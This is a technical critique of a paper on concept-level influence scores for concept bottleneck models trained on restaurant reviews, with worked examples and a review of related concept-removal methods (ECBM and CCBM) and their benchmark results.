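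For example, a model with three ratings might have these weights for food and noise: +0.8 and −0.5 for high, +0.6 and +0.5 for middle, and −0.8 and 0 for low. If the model is split evenly between high and middle on one review, the sensitivity of the "high" probability is 0.05 for food and −0.25 for noise. If it is split evenly between high and low on a second review, the sensitivities are 0.40 and −0.125. Food has the larger average sensitivity in absolute value, 0.225 against −0.188. But if the first review has a self-influence of 10 and the second a self-influence of 2, the average CLIF scores are 0.65 for food and −1.375 for noise, so noise has the larger score in absolute value.

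### What a negative score means

If the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction, self-influence cannot be negative. A CLIF score then has the same sign as the sensitivity, so a negative score means that raising the concept lowers the output.

Sun and colleagues call the concept with the most negative score the "most harmful", but lowering the output can make a prediction better or worse. Suppose the output is a single number of stars and the model predicts 4. The score for noise is negative whether the reviewer gave 2 stars or 5, but raising the noise value brings the prediction closer to the truth in the first case and takes it further away in the second.

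The formula for training examples begins with a minus sign, but the concept formula does not. Adding one would flip the sign of every concept score, so the food concept would appear harmful and the noise concept helpful.

In a neural network, the Hessian may not be positive definite. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) reports that negative curvatures made up 7% of the total magnitude of the 100 largest curvatures in one trained network. Suppose a review's gradient is 1 in each of two directions, with curvatures of 4 and −0.5. Its self-influence is $1/4 - 1/0.5 = -1.75$, so food scores −1.4 and noise +0.875, the opposite signs to their unchanged weights of +0.8 and −0.5. Damping of 1 would raise the curvatures to 5 and 0.5 and the self-influence to 2.2, which restores the signs. Sun and colleagues do not mention damping.

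### A product without a derivation

Lin and colleagues derive their influence formulas for CBMs from specific changes to the training data. Sun and colleagues give no such derivation for their concept score, and the formula doesn't correspond to removing a concept or to changing its weight in training.

There is a derived formula for a closely related question. The pixel-level influence function of Koh and Liang estimates how a test loss would change if one slightly altered a training input and refitted the model. The inputs of a label predictor are concept values, so for concept $j$ the formula becomes

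$$-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial c_j} \nabla L(z)$$

The last factor describes how the training example's effect on the parameters changes with the concept value. It is a separate vector for each concept, so it can affect how the concepts rank.

To compare this with CLIF, suppose a label predictor estimates how far a rating is above the average, again with weights of +0.8 for food and −0.5 for noise. Each concept is now coded as +1 or −1, and the two are balanced and uncorrelated in the training set, so the average Hessian of half the squared error is the identity matrix. One training review has $c = (1, 1)$, meaning good food in a loud room. The model predicts 0.3, but the true value is 1.3.

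The error is 1, the gradient is $(-1, -1)$ and the self-influence is 2, so CLIF gives food +1.6 and noise −1.0. In the derived formula, the change in the gradient is $w_j c$ with the error subtracted in position $j$, which is $(-0.2, 0.8)$ for food and $(-0.5, -1.5)$ for noise. If the test example is the same review, the scores are +0.6 for food and −2.0 for noise, so noise matters more than food, the reverse of CLIF's order. The signs of the derived scores also have a definite meaning: recording slightly more noise in the training review and refitting would lower the loss on the test review, and recording better food would raise it.

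### The combined loss

Sun and colleagues also add the concept scores to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{combined}}(z) = L(z) + \gamma \sum_j I_{\text{concept}}(c_j, z)$$

According to the paper, $\gamma$ "balances regularization, minimizing harmful influences". But training lowers the whole expression, and the easiest way to lower a sum of signed scores is to make them more negative, which the paper labels as harmful. Opposite scores also cancel, so two concepts with scores of +5 and −5 together add nothing to the loss.

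Another problem is that the combined loss has no minimum if $\hat{y}$ is a raw score and $L$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and the one Tan and colleagues use. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores, so subtracting 10 from the weight of food for all five ratings doesn't change the probabilities, the cross-entropy or the self-influence. But it lowers the added term by $10\gamma$ times the self-influence, and one can repeat the subtraction indefinitely. A penalty on large weights could prevent this, but the formula doesn't include one.

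It is unclear whether any of the trained models used this loss. Sun and colleagues give no value for $\gamma$ and do not vary it in any experiment. They do report a weight of 0.5, but it is for the concept loss, whose weight Tan and colleagues also call $\gamma$.

An earlier method, *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021), avoids the problem with signs. It lets a person mark the parts of an input that a classifier should ignore. For each marked feature, it multiplies the input gradient by a term from the influence function, squares the product and adds the square to the loss. The square is smallest when the product is zero, so training pushes the model to stop using the marked features.

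Like CLIF's concept score, this is the product of a sensitivity and an influence term, but its influence term has a separate value for each feature. Shao and colleagues also replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which reduces computation. On handwritten digits with misleading grey patches, training took 9 minutes, compared with 7 using input gradients alone. CLIF's combined loss keeps the inverse Hessian, which changes whenever the parameters do, and Sun and colleagues do not explain how they would recompute it during training.

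### What self-influence could add

Self-influence has an established use in finding mislabelled data. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails and simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. This order recovered the test accuracy with fewer checks than checking by highest training loss or at random. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses a similar test to compare methods of measuring influence. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) uses self-influence to measure how much a language model has memorised an example.

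In CLIF, self-influence could serve as a weight in an average over reviews:

$$\frac{\sum_i S(z_i) \, \partial \hat{y}_i / \partial c_j}{\sum_i S(z_i)}$$

This is a weighted average of sensitivities, so it has the same units as a sensitivity. It would show which concepts the output responds to most in reviews that are hard for the model. A developer who wants to know where a CBM performs poorly might prefer it to a plain average. But with a linear label predictor and one fixed raw score, both averages equal the concept's weight, so the weighting helps only when sensitivities vary between reviews.

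The result would also depend on which parameters the Hessian covers, which Sun and colleagues do not specify. If it covers only the label predictor's 70 parameters, including the intercepts, self-influence measures how hard the rating is to predict from the concept values. If it also covers the language model, there may be billions of parameters, and a review can have high self-influence because of its unusual wording.

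Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found that the choice of layers matters for influence scores in language models. They added noise to the training data for eight language tasks, used influence scores from different layers to decide which 30% of the examples to remove, and retrained the models. They found the middle attention layers more useful than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended. For CLIF, using different layers would change how much each review counts in an average, but not the order of concepts within a single review.

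There is also some doubt about what self-influence measures in a large network. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) showed that the effect an influence function predicts fades as training continues, and illustrated this with BERT, one of the models that CLIF uses. A high score may still flag a strange example even if it poorly predicts the effect of refitting. The size of the gradient may be enough for flagging such examples, and *DIPBox* (2026) uses it as a substitute that takes less computation and requires no Hessian.

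Weighting by self-influence also gives more weight to bad data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that mislabelled examples and outliers tend to have high self-influence, while clean examples usually have low self-influence. If an annotator records a five-star review as one star, and its self-influence is 500, that review counts for more than 200 ordinary reviews with a self-influence of 2. The average would then mostly reflect that review's sensitivities, so a developer would need to check the reviews with the highest self-influence for errors before using the average.

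## What did the CLIF experiments find, and how much do they show?

Sun and colleagues gave 100 training reviews wrong labels and saw accuracy fall by 2 to 3 percentage points. When they set the weight of those reviews to zero, accuracy returned almost exactly to its starting level. They take this as evidence that influence functions can find bad training data. But they had picked the 100 reviews themselves, so the recovery doesn't depend on any influence score. The paper gives even less evidence for the concept scores, because it reports how they change when the researchers alter a concept, but not how the model's ratings or accuracy change.

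### Where the reviews come from

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built the main dataset to test methods of explaining language models. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 English reviews from the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, changing one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leaving everything else the same. In one example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two stars.

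The dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five people gave each text a star rating. A label needs agreement from at least three of the five. Researchers could use the rewritten pairs to check whether a concept score predicts the concept's real effect, but Sun and colleagues do not.

CLIF uses the smaller of CEBaB's two training sets, which has 1,755 reviews. This set includes only one text from each family of rewrites, so a model cannot learn the effect of an aspect by comparing two versions of a review. Sun and colleagues also use 1,673 validation reviews and 1,685 test reviews. Some training labels were doubtful before anyone corrupted the set, because Abraham and colleagues put a whole family in the training data if the labellers failed to agree about any text in it. Abraham and colleagues left out texts without an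 agreed rating when they trained their own rating models, but Sun and colleagues report the full count of 1,755.

Sun and colleagues attribute CEBaB to a different source, a 2021 conference paper whose title describes a corpus for Chinese sentiment analysis. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "CEBaB"* gives the language as English, and the reviews quoted in the CLIF paper are in English. *ASAP* (2021) is a Chinese dataset of restaurant reviews, but it is a separate dataset, with 46,730 reviews labelled for 18 aspects. The CLIF paper's reference for RoBERTa is also wrong, and leads to RobBERT, a Dutch language model.

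CEBaB has four concepts, but Sun and colleagues report 13. The other nine seem to come from Tan and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT to suggest more concepts for restaurant reviews and to label them. The additions were cleanliness, price, location, menu variety, waiting time, waiting area, parking, Wi-Fi and whether the restaurant suits children. Tan and colleagues then trained on only 10 of the 13, because nearly every label for the other three was "unknown" (99.4% for Wi-Fi and 98.0% for parking). Sun and colleagues do not mention leaving any out. The size of the test set also suggests that they took their data from Tan and colleagues, since both papers report 1,685 test reviews and the version on Hugging Face has 1,689.

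The second dataset has 3,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, with 2,000 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. Tan and colleagues had split 3,000 Yelp reviews the same way and used ChatGPT to produce every concept label. They found that on CEBaB, ChatGPT's labels matched human ones in 69% of cases for ambiance and 79% for service, with food and noise in between. If Sun and colleagues used the same Yelp data, many of its concept labels are probably wrong.

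### Mislabelling 100 reviews

Sun and colleagues built a CBM on each of the five language models and measured its accuracy. They then gave 100 randomly chosen training reviews an obviously wrong label and measured accuracy again. Finally, they set the weight of those 100 reviews to zero. On CEBaB, 100 reviews are 5.7% of the training set. The paper does not give the number of mislabelled reviews for Yelp. The accuracies below are for the star rating, in percent:

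| Dataset | Language model | Original labels | Wrong labels added | Weights set to zero | Drop from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | GPT-2 | 68.13 | 66.13 | 68.11 | 2.00 |
| CEBaB | BERT | 71.28 | 68.78 | 71.29 | 2.50 |
| CEBaB | RoBERTa | 71.51 | 68.61 | 71.38 | 2.90 |
| CEBaB | Qwen2.5-3B | 82.68 | 80.53 | 82.65 | 2.15 |
| CEBaB | Llama3.2-3B | 84.35 | 82.27 | 84.32 | 2.08 |
| Yelp | Qwen2.5-3B | 83.42 | 81.27 | 83.38 | 2.15 |
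| Yelp | Llama3.2-3B | 85.17 | 83.02 | 85.13 | 2.15 |

RoBERTa lost the most accuracy, although Sun and colleagues write that BERT did. They attribute BERT's sensitivity to reading text in both directions, while GPT-2 reads only from left to right. The corrected figures still fit this explanation, because RoBERTa also reads in both directions and the three left-to-right models lost the least. But the CBMs also differ in size and training settings, and five models are too few to separate these causes.

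Concept prediction accuracy also fell, by 1.20 points for RoBERTa and up to 2.50 for BERT. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers corrupted concept labels as well as star ratings. If they corrupted only the ratings, the errors must have harmed the concept predictor through joint training.

### What the recovery tests

The result shows that mislabelled reviews do harm and that removing them undoes it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the influence function can "accurately identify misleading samples", but the experiment didn't test this. The function would have had to separate the mislabelled reviews from the rest without being told which they were. The researchers already had the list, and they would have zeroed the same 100 weights without computing any influence scores.

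A test of detection would rank all 1,755 training reviews by influence and count how many of the 100 mislabelled ones come near the top. A random ranking would put about six of them in the first 100. The paper gives no such count. It also doesn't compare influence with simpler ways of finding errors, such as ranking the reviews by training loss. Koh and Liang made that comparison when they looked for mislabelled emails.

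Sun and colleagues also say that the recovery required no retraining, but they do not explain how. A review's weight is a factor in the training loss, so changing it has no effect on a model that has already finished training. To change the model, one must either train again with the new weights or use the influence function to estimate where retraining would lead. With a Hessian $H$ summed over the training set, the estimate for removing a set $B$ of reviews is

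$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \hat\theta + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in B} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the parameters of the model that learned from the wrong labels. The paper doesn't describe this step. If the researchers did use it, the recovery would be a striking result, since such estimates become less reliable as one removes more data, and they are already shaky for neural networks. If they trained again without the 100 reviews, the recovery is unsurprising, but then the method does need retraining.

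### How reliable are the accuracy figures?

The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs. On CEBaB, the drop of 2 to 3 points means the models got 34 to 49 more of the 1,685 test reviews wrong. On Yelp, a drop of 2.15 points is about 11 reviews out of 500. Accuracy fell in all seven comparisons, as one would expect from wrong labels, so the effect is probably real. The difference of 0.4 points between BERT and RoBERTa is only about seven reviews, too few to rank the two models without repeated runs.

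Other choices in the set-up can affect accuracy as much as the wrong labels. Tan and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.04% for a CBM on GPT-2 that learned only from CEBaB's human concept labels. The CLIF paper's baseline is 68.13%, and the gap between the two is twice the drop that the 100 wrong labels caused.

At least some of the reported accuracies must be averages. A single run on the 500 Yelp reviews can only give a multiple of 0.2 points, and none of the six Yelp accuracies is one. On CEBaB, one test review is worth about 0.06 points, but for four of the five models the accuracy after the reset is within 0.03 points of the original. Tan and colleagues average their results over six runs, but the Yelp figure of 83.42% would take at least eight. Averaging the accuracies of batches of different sizes could also produce such figures.

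Two other patterns are harder to explain. The paper gives four scores for each model on CEBaB, all to two decimal places. For the three smaller models, the drop from original to corrupted labels is an exact multiple of 0.1 points in 11 of the 12 comparisons. With measured scores, one would expect this of about one drop in ten. Qwen and Llama also have the same shortfall after the reset on every score. On CEBaB it is 0.03 points for rating accuracy, rating F1 and concept accuracy, and 0.04 for concept F1. On Yelp it is 0.04 for both rating scores. Two models with different starting scores would rarely match this closely.

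Sun and colleagues do not comment on either pattern. An undescribed step in processing the results might explain the patterns, but checking this would require the models' individual predictions. The paper, dated 19 May 2026, does not link to code or predictions, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no revised version or published reply.

The F1 scores may not all have been calculated the same way. For five-star reviews, F1 combines the share of a model's five-star predictions that are correct with the share of actual five-star reviews it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for all five ratings, counting each rating equally. For the CBMs on GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, macro F1 is 10 to 12 points higher than accuracy, while for Qwen and Llama the two are within half a point. Macro F1 can exceed accuracy if a model does best on the rare ratings. But for ordinary BERT models trained on the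 same 1,755 reviews, Abraham and colleagues report a macro F1 of 70% and Tan and colleagues report 79%. The most likely explanation is that Tan and colleagues calculated the score differently and that Sun and colleagues, who say they replicated the original CBM, used Tan and colleagues' calculation for the smaller models.

### Can the models recognise the concepts?

A concept score is informative only if the concept value means roughly what its name suggests. In the CLIF experiments, concept accuracy with the original labels is 71.77% for GPT-2, 74.64% for BERT and 76.19% for RoBERTa. For the same three models, Tan and colleagues report concept accuracy of 90% to 91% with 10 concepts, including those that ChatGPT added. The CLIF paper does not discuss this gap.

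These accuracies are low given how often "unknown" is the right answer. In Tan and colleagues' figures for CEBaB and Yelp combined, "unknown" makes up 76.3% of the labels, averaged over all 13 concepts. A program that always answered "unknown" would therefore match or beat all three of the smaller models. The comparison is rough, since the shares in CEBaB's test set may differ, and with only 10 concepts the figure would be 70.1%. The models did learn something about the concepts, since their concept F1 is 64% to 66% and a program that always gave the same answer would score below 30%.

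Llama's concept accuracy is much higher, at 83.92%. Sun and colleagues report influence scores only for Llama, so the smaller models' lower accuracy does not affect those scores.

### Scores for individual reviews

Sun and colleagues list the three most harmful and three most helpful training reviews in each dataset, change their labels and report the new influence scores. In the tables, harmful reviews have negative scores and helpful ones have positive scores. These signs are the reverse of those in the paper's printed formula, where a positive score means that a training review raises the test loss. The researchers presumably dropped the minus sign when computing the scores.

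On CEBaB, the most harmful review's score rose from −25.39 to −19.71, and the second most harmful review's score rose from −23.17 to −19.71. The scores of the three most helpful reviews, all close to 37.8, fell by 1% to 3%. The changes were larger on Yelp, at 29% to 33% for harmful reviews and 9% to 15% for helpful ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that influence functions can pinpoint the reviews that matter and that changing their labels is a workable way to clean data.

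The changes for the helpful reviews are surprisingly small. Suppose a model with two possible ratings gives the correct rating of a training review a probability of 0.9. In logistic regression, the review's effect on the parameters is proportional to the error, which is 0.1. Switching the label to the wrong one changes the error to 0.9 in the opposite direction. With the model held fixed, a helpful score of 37.83 would become a harmful score of about −340, but the paper reports 37.42.

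This may be because the new label was only one star away from the old one, or because the researchers refitted the model before computing the new scores. Another possible reason is that, in a jointly trained CBM, part of the influence comes from the concept labels, which stay the same when the rating changes. The paper doesn't say which labels the reviews received or which test reviews the scores refer to. It also doesn't report the test loss or accuracy after these changes, so readers can't check whether the reviews called harmful did any harm.

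### Scores for concepts

For concepts, Sun and colleagues report only two rows of results for each dataset, again with Llama:

| Concept | CEBaB, before | CEBaB, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful | −5.67 | −3.21 | −4.92 | −2.85 |
| Most helpful | 4.87 | 6.02 | 3.76 | 5.18 |

"After" means after the researchers disrupted the harmful concept or enhanced the helpful one. They take the results to mean that the harmful concept interferes less with predictions and the helpful one contributes more. They also say that such adjustments make the model more interpretable and its predictions more stable, but they report no measurement of either.

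The paper does not name the concepts, so a reader cannot tell whether the most harmful one is noise, which might lower ratings, or something like Wi-Fi, which the reviews rarely mention. It is also unclear how the researchers altered the concepts, by how much, and in which reviews.

A change in the CLIF score also doesn't show that a concept has gained or lost influence on the rating. If the model outputs a raw score, altering a concept value doesn't affect the concept sensitivity, but it does change the prediction and therefore the review's self-influence, which is the other factor in the CLIF score.

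Suppose the harmful concept is noise, with a weight of −0.5, and the review's self-influence is 11.34. The CLIF score is then −5.67. If changing the noise value brings the prediction closer to the true rating and self-influence falls to 6.42, the score becomes −3.21, even though an extra 0.1 of noise still lowers the output by 0.05. Similarly, because self-influence grows with the error, the rise from 4.87 to 6.02 could mean that enhancing the helpful concept made the prediction worse.

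It is also unclear whether the researchers reversed the sign of the concept scores, as they apparently did for training reviews. If they did, the concept they call most harmful raises the output.

A direct test of the claim would change a named concept in the test reviews and record what happens to the ratings. Tan and colleagues had already done something similar with test-time interventions on CBMs built on BERT and GPT-2. Accuracy rose substantially as they corrected more concepts and fell as they assigned more concepts at random. The experiment shows that altering concept values changes the models' answers, but it does not rank the concepts.

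### Three pairs of similar reviews

Sun and colleagues also identified the most influential training review for each of three test reviews. In the first pair, which had an influence score of 42.15, both reviewers praised the service and promised to return. In the second, with a score of 38.72, one reviewer complained about salty pasta and overcooked steak, and the other about oversalted risotto and dry chicken. In the third, with a score of 35.98, both complained about loud music and dim lighting.

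The researchers conclude that influence functions capture similarity in meaning. The matches are sensible, but the researchers don't explain how they chose the three test reviews, or how often the most influential training review is about something else.

The formula also makes some similarity likely. In a linear layer, a review's gradient is its error multiplied by the layer's inputs, so two reviews with similar inputs tend to have a large influence on each other. This makes the pairs hard to interpret without a comparison. A search for training reviews that share words with the test review might have found the same three, and Kowal and colleagues warn that standard influence functions often favour such overlap. If the review of the oversalted risotto shaped the model's rating of the salty pasta, deleting that review and refitting the model should change the rating more than deleting another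 training review equally similar in wording.

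## What changes if a concept is removed and the model refitted?

Suppose a developer removes the noise concept from a restaurant-rating CBM and refits the model. The concept predictor no longer learns to predict noise from the reviews, which may change how it predicts food and service, and the label predictor learns to predict the rating from the remaining concepts. Concept-removal influence is the combined effect of these changes.

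Hu and colleagues derived an estimate of the effect of removing a concept and refitting the model, for editable CBMs (ECBMs). Lin and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Hu's, use the same derivation for controllable CBMs (CCBMs). Sun and colleagues cite neither paper, although both appeared before CLIF and apply influence functions to the concepts of a CBM.

The two teams want to edit a model already in use. Doctors may find that a concept is misleading, or a hospital may decide that a demographic concept is discriminatory. The direct way is to delete the concept and retrain the model. On the knee x-rays, this took Hu and colleagues over four hours, while their estimate of the retrained model took under three minutes.

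### Keeping the dimensions the same

An influence function estimates how much each parameter changes, so the model must have the same set of parameters before and after refitting. Deleting a concept breaks this condition because the last layer of the concept predictor loses a row of weights and the label predictor loses an input.

Hu and colleagues solve this by putting the missing row back and filling it with zeros. If the refitted model has only food and service, the padded version returns food, service and a zero. A linear label predictor multiplies that zero by some weight and adds nothing to the rating, so the padded model gives the same answers as the smaller one. (This works as described if the label predictor receives the raw output of the last layer. After a sigmoid, a row of zeros would give 0.5, a constant that the intercept would have to absorb.)

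Now the concept predictor can be updated. Let $\theta$ be its parameters, $L_j(\theta)$ the loss on concept $j$ summed over the training set, and $M$ the set of concepts to remove. The original training minimised the sum of all the $L_j$, and refitting would minimise the sum without those in $M$. The estimate is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - H_{-M}^{-1} \sum_{j \notin M} \nabla L_j(\hat\theta)$$

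where $H_{-M}$ is the Hessian of the remaining loss. This is one step of Newton's method, which fits a bowl to the loss, using the slope and curvature at the current parameters, and jumps to the bottom of the bowl. If the loss really is quadratic, one step reaches the exact minimum.

A second Newton step updates the label predictor. Let $c'_i$ be the new concept values for training example $i$, with zeros for the removed concepts, and let $w$ be the label predictor's weights:

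$$w_{\text{new}} = \hat w - H_Y^{-1} \sum_i \nabla_w L_Y(\hat w;\, c'_i, y_i)$$

Here $H_Y$ is the Hessian of the answer loss. Finally, one deletes the rows of zeros and the weights that went with them.

The derivation assumes sequential training, but CLIF's models use joint training. For these models, the first formula would need another term for the loss on the answer.

### Why the other concepts can change

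When training has converged, the gradients of all the concept losses add up to zero. Splitting the sum into remaining and removed concepts gives

$$\sum_{j \notin M} \nabla L_j(\hat\theta) = - \sum_{r \in M} \nabla L_r(\hat\theta)$$

At the original fit, the loss gradient from the removed concept cancels the gradient from the remaining concepts. Deleting the concept leaves only the remaining concepts' gradient, which the Newton step uses to estimate the refitted parameters.

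Whether removing a concept changes the predictions for the others depends on which parameters they share. If each concept has its own output weights (a "head") on top of a frozen encoder, the food head's parameters affect only the food loss, so training brings the food gradient to zero independently of the other concepts. Both sides of the equation are then zero, and removing the noise concept leaves the predicted food and service values unchanged. The noise head can be dropped and the label predictor refitted without the first Newton step, which would change nothing.

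If the concepts share a trainable encoder, its parameters are a compromise between the concepts' losses. For example, suppose the encoder has a single parameter $\theta$, the food loss is $\tfrac{3}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$ and the noise loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 5)^2$. Food alone would put $\theta$ at 1 and noise alone at 5. Training on both gives $\theta = 2$, where the food gradient is 3 and the noise gradient is −3. After noise is removed, the curvature is 3 and the Newton step moves $\theta$ by $-3/3$, to 1. The model now predicts food better because it no longer has to predict noise. Removing a concept can also make predictions of another worse, since learning one concept sometimes helps an encoder recognise another.

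The standard influence function would give a different answer. Hu and colleagues weight the removed concept's loss by $\epsilon$, so that $\epsilon = 1$ is the original model and $\epsilon = 0$ is the model without the concept. An influence function takes the slope of the fitted $\theta$ at $\epsilon = 1$, where the curvature still includes noise and equals 4, and extrapolates linearly to $\epsilon = 0$. This moves $\theta$ by $-3/4$, to 1.25. In general, if the removed concept supplies a share $s$ of the curvature in some direction, the influence function gives only $1 - s$ of the true movement in that direction, assuming a quadratic loss and the full Hessian.

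For the two pulls to be equal, training must also have reached a minimum. If a developer stopped earlier, the gradients of all the concepts do not sum to zero, and the formula includes this leftover in its step, so it would change the model even with no concept removed. Running the edit with $M$ empty would show how much of an estimated influence comes from unfinished training, but Hu and colleagues do not report this check.

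### Directions with no curvature

The remaining losses do not depend on the noise head's weights, so $H_{-M}$ has zero curvature in those directions and cannot be inverted as it stands.

One remedy is to restrict the Hessian to the other parameters and set the noise row to zero by hand. Another is to damp the Hessian with a small constant $\delta$, but this alone doesn't delete the concept. The gradient for the noise head is zero, so the step is $0/\delta = 0$, and the head keeps its old weights. Unless someone sets those weights to zero, the model still produces noise values and passes them to the label predictor.

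Nothing in Hu and colleagues' formula forces the row to stay at zero, although they write that their restriction keeps it there. The algorithm in their appendix deletes the row only after updating the label predictor. But its first step sets the removed concept to zero in all the data, which may be meant to include the predicted values.

The label predictor has the same flat direction, because the weight on an input that is always zero has no effect on the prediction. Suppose the true rating, measured from the average, is $0.8 \cdot \text{food} - 0.5 \cdot \text{noise}$. Each concept is +1 or −1, and the two agree in 80% of reviews because restaurants with good food tend to be crowded. Their correlation is then 0.6. If noise is removed and the model refitted, least squares lowers the weight on food from 0.8 to $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$, because that weight now also captures part of the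 effect of noise.

A Newton step restricted to the food weight gives exactly this result. The average gradient is 0.3 and the curvature is 1, so the weight falls by 0.3. This step requires a Hessian computed from the new concept values. The theorem in the ECBM paper uses that Hessian, but the algorithms in the appendix use one computed from the old values. The old Hessian still includes the correlation between food and noise, and the resulting step lowers the food weight to 0.33. Half the mean squared error is 0.080 for the refitted predictor, 0.094 for the one with a weight of 0.33, and 0.125 when noise is dropped and nothing is adjusted. The less accurate step therefore still achieves about two thirds of the error reduction that refitting would.

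For the real models, the curvature has to be approximated. The concept predictor is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. Hu and colleagues replace its Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, built from the gradients of individual examples, plus a damping term $\delta$. They describe $\delta$ as small but don't give its value.

The EK-FAC algorithm in the appendix measures the curvature of all the concept losses, including those of the concepts being removed. In the example with one encoder parameter, the update would therefore stop at 1.25 instead of 1. But this lets a developer use one approximate inverse for every concept they want to test. The algorithm also averages the curvature over the training set, while the update sums the gradients. The code presumably rescales one of them, since the step would otherwise be too long by a factor of up to $n$, the number of training examples.

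### Results on four datasets

Hu and colleagues compared their estimate with retraining from scratch on the x-rays (OAI), the bird photographs (CUB) and CelebA. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling. Hu and colleagues used 8 of these attributes as answers and the other 32 as concepts. Lin and colleagues added Derm7pt, which has 1,011 images of skin lesions. Its concepts are seven criteria that dermatologists use, and its answer is whether the lesion is melanoma.

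The researchers removed concepts at random, 1 of 10 on OAI and 10 of 112 on CUB, and repeated this with five random seeds. They do not say how many they removed on CelebA or Derm7pt. The "direct" column shows the estimate computed with the Hessian, without EK-FAC.

| Dataset | F1, refitted | Minutes, refitted | F1, estimated | Minutes, estimated | F1, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAI | 0.8448 | 258.84 | 0.8403 | 2.36 | 0.8214 |
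| CUB | 0.7811 | 87.21 | 0.7787 | 0.59 | 0.7579 |
| CelebA | 0.3776 | 355.85 | 0.3761 | 2.48 | 0.3609 |
| Derm7pt | 0.7697 | 36.11 | 0.7609 | 0.30 | 0.7421 |

The estimate is between 110 and 150 times as fast as refitting. The text of the ECBM paper says it takes 22–30% of the retraining time, but the paper's own figures give about 1%. Runtimes vary between runs (Hu and colleagues report a variation of 42 minutes for retraining on OAI), but by far too little to matter here.

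The direct version does worse everywhere, by 0.015 to 0.021, although it should be more faithful. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network's Hessian is often nearly singular, so inverting it introduces large errors. If they are right, damping and the choice of curvature matrix affect the result more than the error from taking a single step does.

For the first three datasets, Lin and colleagues report the same CCBM retraining scores as the earlier paper, to the fourth decimal, and estimates that differ from the earlier ones by less than 0.001, so these figures are not an independent replication. Only Derm7pt is new, and it has the largest gap of the four between estimate and refitting, at 0.0088. Derm7pt has only seven concepts, so removing one may have changed the model more.

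On the other three datasets, the gap is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. However, each seed also removed different concepts, so the spread reflects both random variation in training and the choice of concept. Comparing the two models separately for each removed concept would be a more precise test.

A bigger problem is that the benchmark includes no unedited model. If removing a concept barely affects F1, leaving the model unchanged would also give a score close to the refitted model's. Much lighter edits in the same benchmark give a rough idea of the missing score. F1 was 0.881 when Hu and colleagues retrained the OAI model without 3% of the x-rays, and 0.883 when they retrained it after changing one concept label in 3% of them. Retraining without a whole concept lowered F1 to 0.845, and the estimate was 0.840. So on OAI the estimate captured a real fall of nearly 0.04, but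 slightly overstated it.

The results on the other datasets are less informative. On CelebA, the same comparison suggests a fall of at most 0.005, against a spread of 0.035 between runs. On CUB, Lin and colleagues report about 0.780 for the original model in a separate experiment, so refitting without ten random concepts apparently changed nothing. This is plausible because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, and eight yes-or-no attributes could in principle distinguish 200 species. But if refitting changed nothing, the original model's F1 would be about as close to the refitted F1 as the estimate was.

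Two further baselines would be easy to run. One would delete the concept from the trained model and change nothing else. The other would keep the concept predictor unchanged and refit the label predictor. Hu and colleagues write in an appendix that refitting this single linear layer takes little computation and is more accurate than estimating it. The second baseline would therefore show how much is gained from the difficult part of the method, the Newton step on the ResNet-18.

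### From an edited model to an importance score

The Newton steps produce millions of parameter changes, but ranking concepts requires a single number per concept. The main text of the ECBM paper says only that the influence function can supply this number. The appendix explains that Hu and colleagues remove one concept, update the model, measure its performance, and then do the same for the next concept. They define a concept's importance as the performance lost when it is removed.

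The score measures how the model's results change, not how much its parameters change. A large change in the weights does not affect the score if the other concepts make up for the loss. The score also describes the whole model and its test data, so it cannot explain why the model classified one particular bird as an albatross. The appendix prints the ten most influential concepts beside photographs of eight bird species, and the same ten appear each time, including orange upperparts and a spatulate bill. Only the labels differ, according to whether that species has the feature.

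Hu and colleagues rank concepts by how much performance drops when each is removed, from the largest loss to the smallest, but they also describe as influential any concept whose removal causes a significant change. A concept whose removal improves the model falls at the bottom of this ranking, where a reader would take it for unimportant. A developer looking for harmful concepts would therefore need to check the bottom of the list.

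Refitting the bird model once for each of its 112 concepts would take almost a week, at 87 minutes per refit. Estimating the effects of all 112 removals would take a little over an hour. Hu and colleagues ranked the concepts by both methods, and nine of the ten most influential under refitting were also in the estimate's top ten.

In an ablation experiment on CUB, they then removed between one and ten of the most influential concepts together, and did the same with the least influential. Removing the top ten lowered F1 by more than 0.025. Lin and colleagues, who report the same experiment, give the drop as from about 0.780 to below 0.755. Removing the bottom ten changed F1 by less than 0.005. In both cases, the estimated F1 stayed within 0.005 of the refitted model's F1.

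This is better evidence than the benchmark because refitting confirms that the removed concepts make a difference. Random removals had almost no effect, so the top ten concepts in the ranking matter much more than ten random ones, while the bottom ten are hard to tell apart from a random choice. Hu and colleagues do not make this comparison within the ablation, and they do not compare their ranking with one based on the label predictor's weights. Reading off the weights takes no time, so a ranking by removal has to do better than a ranking by weights to be worth an hour of computing.

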